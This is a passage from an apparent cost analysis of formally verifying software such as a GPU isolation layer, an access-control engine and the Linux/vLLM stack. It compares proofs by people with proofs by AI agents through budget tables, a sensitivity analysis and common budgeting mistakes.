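The three years start when the team finishes the first proof. *L* should be the size expected at the end of the period, because new code needs proofs too. Linux grew by about 563,000 lines between version 7.1 and the first test release of 7.2. About 430,000 of those lines are code if the usual proportion holds. At that pace, Linux would add 2.4 million lines of code a year. Proving them at $30 a line would cost $72 million, five times as much as repairing proofs after 80,000 changes at $180 each.

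**Cost per line.** For proofs written by people, the budgets use $400 a line, the best-known figure for seL4. This is slightly low, since the same work comes to about $550 per verified line at the assumed labour rate. The $400 also includes designing and writing the code, which took about a sixth of the effort.

The range for the agents is $30 to $90 a line. The low value comes from the proof in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, which cost $30 to $43 a line in full. The high value starts from that proof's $43. A 10,000-line component is 1.5 times the size of xv6, which raises the $43 to about $65 if effort grows with the square of size. Adding a 40% margin for a team that, unlike xv6's, didn't write the code it is verifying brings the figure to about $90.

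**Models and specifications.** xv6's cost per line already includes its specifications and its models of a simple disk and console. *M* covers whatever else a new project needs, including workarounds for the limits of its tools.

*Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes such a case. Binder is the part of the Linux kernel that carries messages between Android apps, and its Rust driver reads untrusted bytes through a union, a piece of memory that the code can interpret as any of several types. The translator to Lean doesn't support unions, so the engineers replaced the union with a plain 40-byte array and added compile-time checks that every field is at the same position as in the real kernel.

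Some of these costs are shared across components. Klaus and her colleagues ran all 92,000 lines of Rust in the kernel through the first stage of their tools, and 27 of the 28 whole-package failures occurred because the tools lacked a model of the kernel's own Rust library. A company would have to pay for that model when verifying its first component, but could reuse it for later ones.

**Cost per change.** For agents, *c* is $180 if no change during the year alters a system-wide invariant, and $780 if 2% of changes do. For people, *c* is about $6,200, excluding routine edits, based on seL4's costs of roughly $300,000 for a changed invariant and $5,800 for a small feature.

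### A 10,000-line isolation layer

Suppose the layer controls which memory each virtual machine and each GPU can reach, and changes 100 times a year.

| Item | People, $400 a line | Agents, low | Agents, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of functional correctness | $4,000,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| Proof that tenants can't learn each other's data | $1,400,000 | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Models of the processor, GPU connection and memory controls | $600,000 | $150,000 | $600,000 |
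| Independent review | $190,000 | $25,000 | $190,000 |
| Three years of changes | $1,860,000 | $54,000 | $234,000 |
| Total | $8.1 million | $0.67 million | $2.1 million |

The second row covers the proof of confidentiality, which xv6's cost per line doesn't include. Proving a second property of the same code adds another *L* × *p*. seL4's security proofs cost about $140 a line at the assumed labour rate, and the figure for agents is a tenth of that, the same ratio used earlier for changed invariants.

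The models row budgets 0.5 to 2 person-years for modeling the servers' processors and the GPU's access to memory, and for testing those models on real hardware.

The review covers 7,000 lines of trusted text, which is 70% of the size of the code, the same ratio as in xv6 without the processor model. Two people reading 50 to 100 lines an hour would cost $24,000 to $48,000. The high value includes repeating the review every year. The column for people uses the high values for models and review, since neither depends much on who writes the proofs.

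### An access-control service

Most of the code in an access-control service stores rules, logs decisions and communicates with other services. Only the engine that takes a request and returns "allow" or "deny" needs a proof. Suppose the engine has 5,000 lines of code and changes 50 times a year.

| Item | People, $400 a line | Agents, low | Agents, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of functional correctness | $2,000,000 | $150,000 | $450,000 |
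| Specification and comparison with the old engine | $900,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| Independent review | $40,000 | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| Three years of changes | $930,000 | $27,000 | $117,000 |
| Total | $3.9 million | $0.48 million | $1.5 million |

The engine has half as many lines as the isolation layer but costs nearly three quarters as much with agents, because the proof is less than a third of its cost. A replacement has to give the same answers as the original, including in undocumented cases. Someone has to find those cases, decide which are mistakes, and run recorded requests through both engines until their answers match.

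The estimate of one to three person-years for that work is the least reliable number in the budget. Amazon spent twice as much effort on compilation, testing and validation for its authorization engine as on specification, proof and code. At that ratio, the second row of the people column would rise from $900,000 to $4 million. A company writing its first access-control engine has no existing behaviour to match, so it would pay far less.

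The review is cheap because the specification is short, at an assumed 1,500 lines.

### The whole stack

The components in the first table, plus the isolation layer and the access-control engine, total about 37 million lines. Three years of growth in Linux alone would raise that to about 44 million. Linux, PyTorch and vLLM together receive 120,000 changes a year.

| Item | People, $400 a line | Agents, low | Agents, high |
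|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | $17.7 billion | $1.3 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Models and specifications | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Independent review, once | $150 million | $25 million | $150 million |
| Three years of changes | $2.2 billion | $65 million | $280 million |
| Total, at least | $20 billion | $1.4 billion | $4.4 billion |

The second row is blank because Linux has no specification and NVIDIA's hardware has no complete public description to base a price on. The review row assumes one line of specification for every six lines of code at the low end, as in SymCrypt, and one for every two at the high end, as in seL4. At the high end, having two people read every line of specification would take about 500 person-years.

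The totals are also lower bounds because they assume that engineers could split all 44 million lines into modules of about 10,000 lines and verify each one separately. Linux's developers did not design it that way. If the code were verified as a single piece and effort grew with the square of its size, verification would cost nearly $8 trillion, based on the earlier figure of $40 a line for the first 10,000 lines.

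One of the line counters that sk used also estimates that writing the kernel from scratch would cost $1.47 billion. That assumes about $135,000 per person-year, and at the rate used here the estimate would be $3.3 billion. Even on the most favourable assumptions, proving the stack correct would therefore cost about as much as rewriting a large part of it. Proving only the isolation layer and the access-control engine correct would cost $1.2 million to $3.6 million in total, less than a thousandth of the cost for the whole stack.

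### Which input moves the total most

The next table starts from a middle estimate, with agents, of about $1.28 million for the isolation layer and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Middle value | Total at the low end | Total at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines that have to be verified together | 5,000 to 20,000 | 10,000 | $0.73 million | $3.5 million |
| Cost per line for functional correctness | $30 to $90 | $60 | $0.98 million | $1.6 million |
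| Changes a year | 50 to 460 | 100 | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Models | $150,000 to $600,000 | $300,000 | $1.1 million | $1.6 million |
| Average cost per change | $180 to $780 | $480 | $1.2 million | $1.4 million |
| Independent review | $25,000 to $190,000 | $100,000 | $1.2 million | $1.4 million |

Size matters most because the first row assumes the square law. Moving 5,000 lines out of the isolation layer saves more than halving the price of the AI model, so it is worth spending a few weeks deciding where to draw the boundary before asking for quotations.

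The number of changes can matter as much as the cost per line. The 460 changes in the table assume that the component sits inside vLLM and that one in fifty vLLM changes touches it. The extra repairs would add over half a million dollars, which is a good reason to put the code in a separate repository with an interface that rarely changes.

The access-control engine's budget, by contrast, depends more on specification work than on the cost per line. Increasing the specification work from one person-year to three adds $600,000, twice as much as raising the cost per line from $30 to $90. Cheaper AI would save little, and a company could save more by retiring old features before specifying them.

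### Buying, testing or auditing instead

The prices below are for the 10,000-line isolation layer over three years, and they buy very different things.

| Option | Price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI bug-hunting every quarter | $120,000 | Faults that the model finds |
| Adopting a verified layer | $150,000 | Whatever the supplier proved |
| Two outside readers, at the start and each year | $140,000 to $270,000 | Faults that the readers notice |
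| Proof by agents | $0.67 million to $2.1 million | Every case the specification covers |
| Proof by people | $8.1 million | The same |
| Traditional high-assurance development | $10 million | Design, code, evaluation and certification |

The first price is based on an assumed cost of $10,000 per campaign, which is what a large AI bug hunt in FFmpeg cost. The adoption price is based on an assumed half a person-year of integration work. The audit price is based on the same reading speed and labour rate as the independent reviews, but a specialist firm would charge more.

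The last row uses a figure of about $1,000 a line. Heiser's blog, microkerneldude, attributes it to Green Hills, which around 2006 estimated the full cost of its own high-assurance microkernel. The same post says that Pistachio, an unverified kernel from a similar university setting, cost a third to half as much as seL4, or roughly $130 to $200 a line. At that price, writing a 10,000-line layer by hand would cost $1.3 million to $2 million before any verification, though AI has probably made the writing cheaper too.

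If the verified layer doesn't cover the GPUs, the company still has to model the GPU connection, which costs $150,000 to $600,000, and prove the missing code. If that code is 2,000 lines, proving its functional correctness adds only $60,000 to $180,000. Using the verified layer therefore saves less than it seems to, because the part it leaves out is the most expensive to model.

vLLM's automatic tests used 13 million minutes of machine time in June 2026. At the $1.20 an hour assumed earlier for a 24-core machine, that is $260,000 a month, or about $136 for each merged change. The real cost is probably higher because many of the machines have GPUs, and Luu puts the value of the donated machines at millions of dollars a year. A routine repair to the xv6 proof cost about $165, so for a fast-moving project, repairing proofs after a change might cost about as much as testing the change does now.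 A vLLM contributor waits one to two hours for test results, about as long as a full check of the xv6 proof takes.

A proof wouldn't make those tests unnecessary. In May 2026 the vLLM team released a version that had passed its automatic tests, then had to publish two emergency fixes within days. One fault broke a model on a new generation of NVIDIA chips when several GPUs shared the work. A proof might have caught it if its hardware model was accurate. The other fault made a different model much slower, and a proof of functional correctness doesn't cover speed. The team now runs speed and accuracy tests every night.

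### How these budgets go wrong

- Some budgets price only the first proof. For the isolation layer with agents, that leaves out a third to a half of the three-year total, and for the access-control engine about 70%.
- Others ignore merges or assume that the current rate will last. Smith's *Project Update*, a vLLM maintainer's slides from spring 2026, gives more than 800 pull requests a month. By June the project was merging 1,918 commits. The two counts may not measure quite the same thing, but a budget based on the first could have been wrong by a factor of two within months.
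- Subscription prices make tokens look almost free. At xv6's rates, AI usage for a 10,000-line layer would cost $4,500 by subscription and about $157,000 at list prices.
- It is easy to count a no-crash proof as functional correctness. Klaus and her colleagues proved that whatever bytes an app sends, Binder's parser returns either a valid object or an error code and never crashes the kernel. Binder's maintainers had also asked for a proof that the driver cleans up exactly what it set up, which needs a larger part of the driver and is still to come. A budget that prices the first property and promises the second will run out of money partway.
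- Nobody pays for the person who understands the proof. One engineer for one day a week costs $60,000 a year, more than three times the agents' repairs in a quiet year. None of the totals above includes this.
- Budgets rarely allow for a proof that nobody finishes. If a team thinks there is a one-in-five chance of having to start again, it should add 20% to the proof rows, or $88,000 to $208,000 for the isolation layer. It should also decide in advance how much it will spend before giving up.
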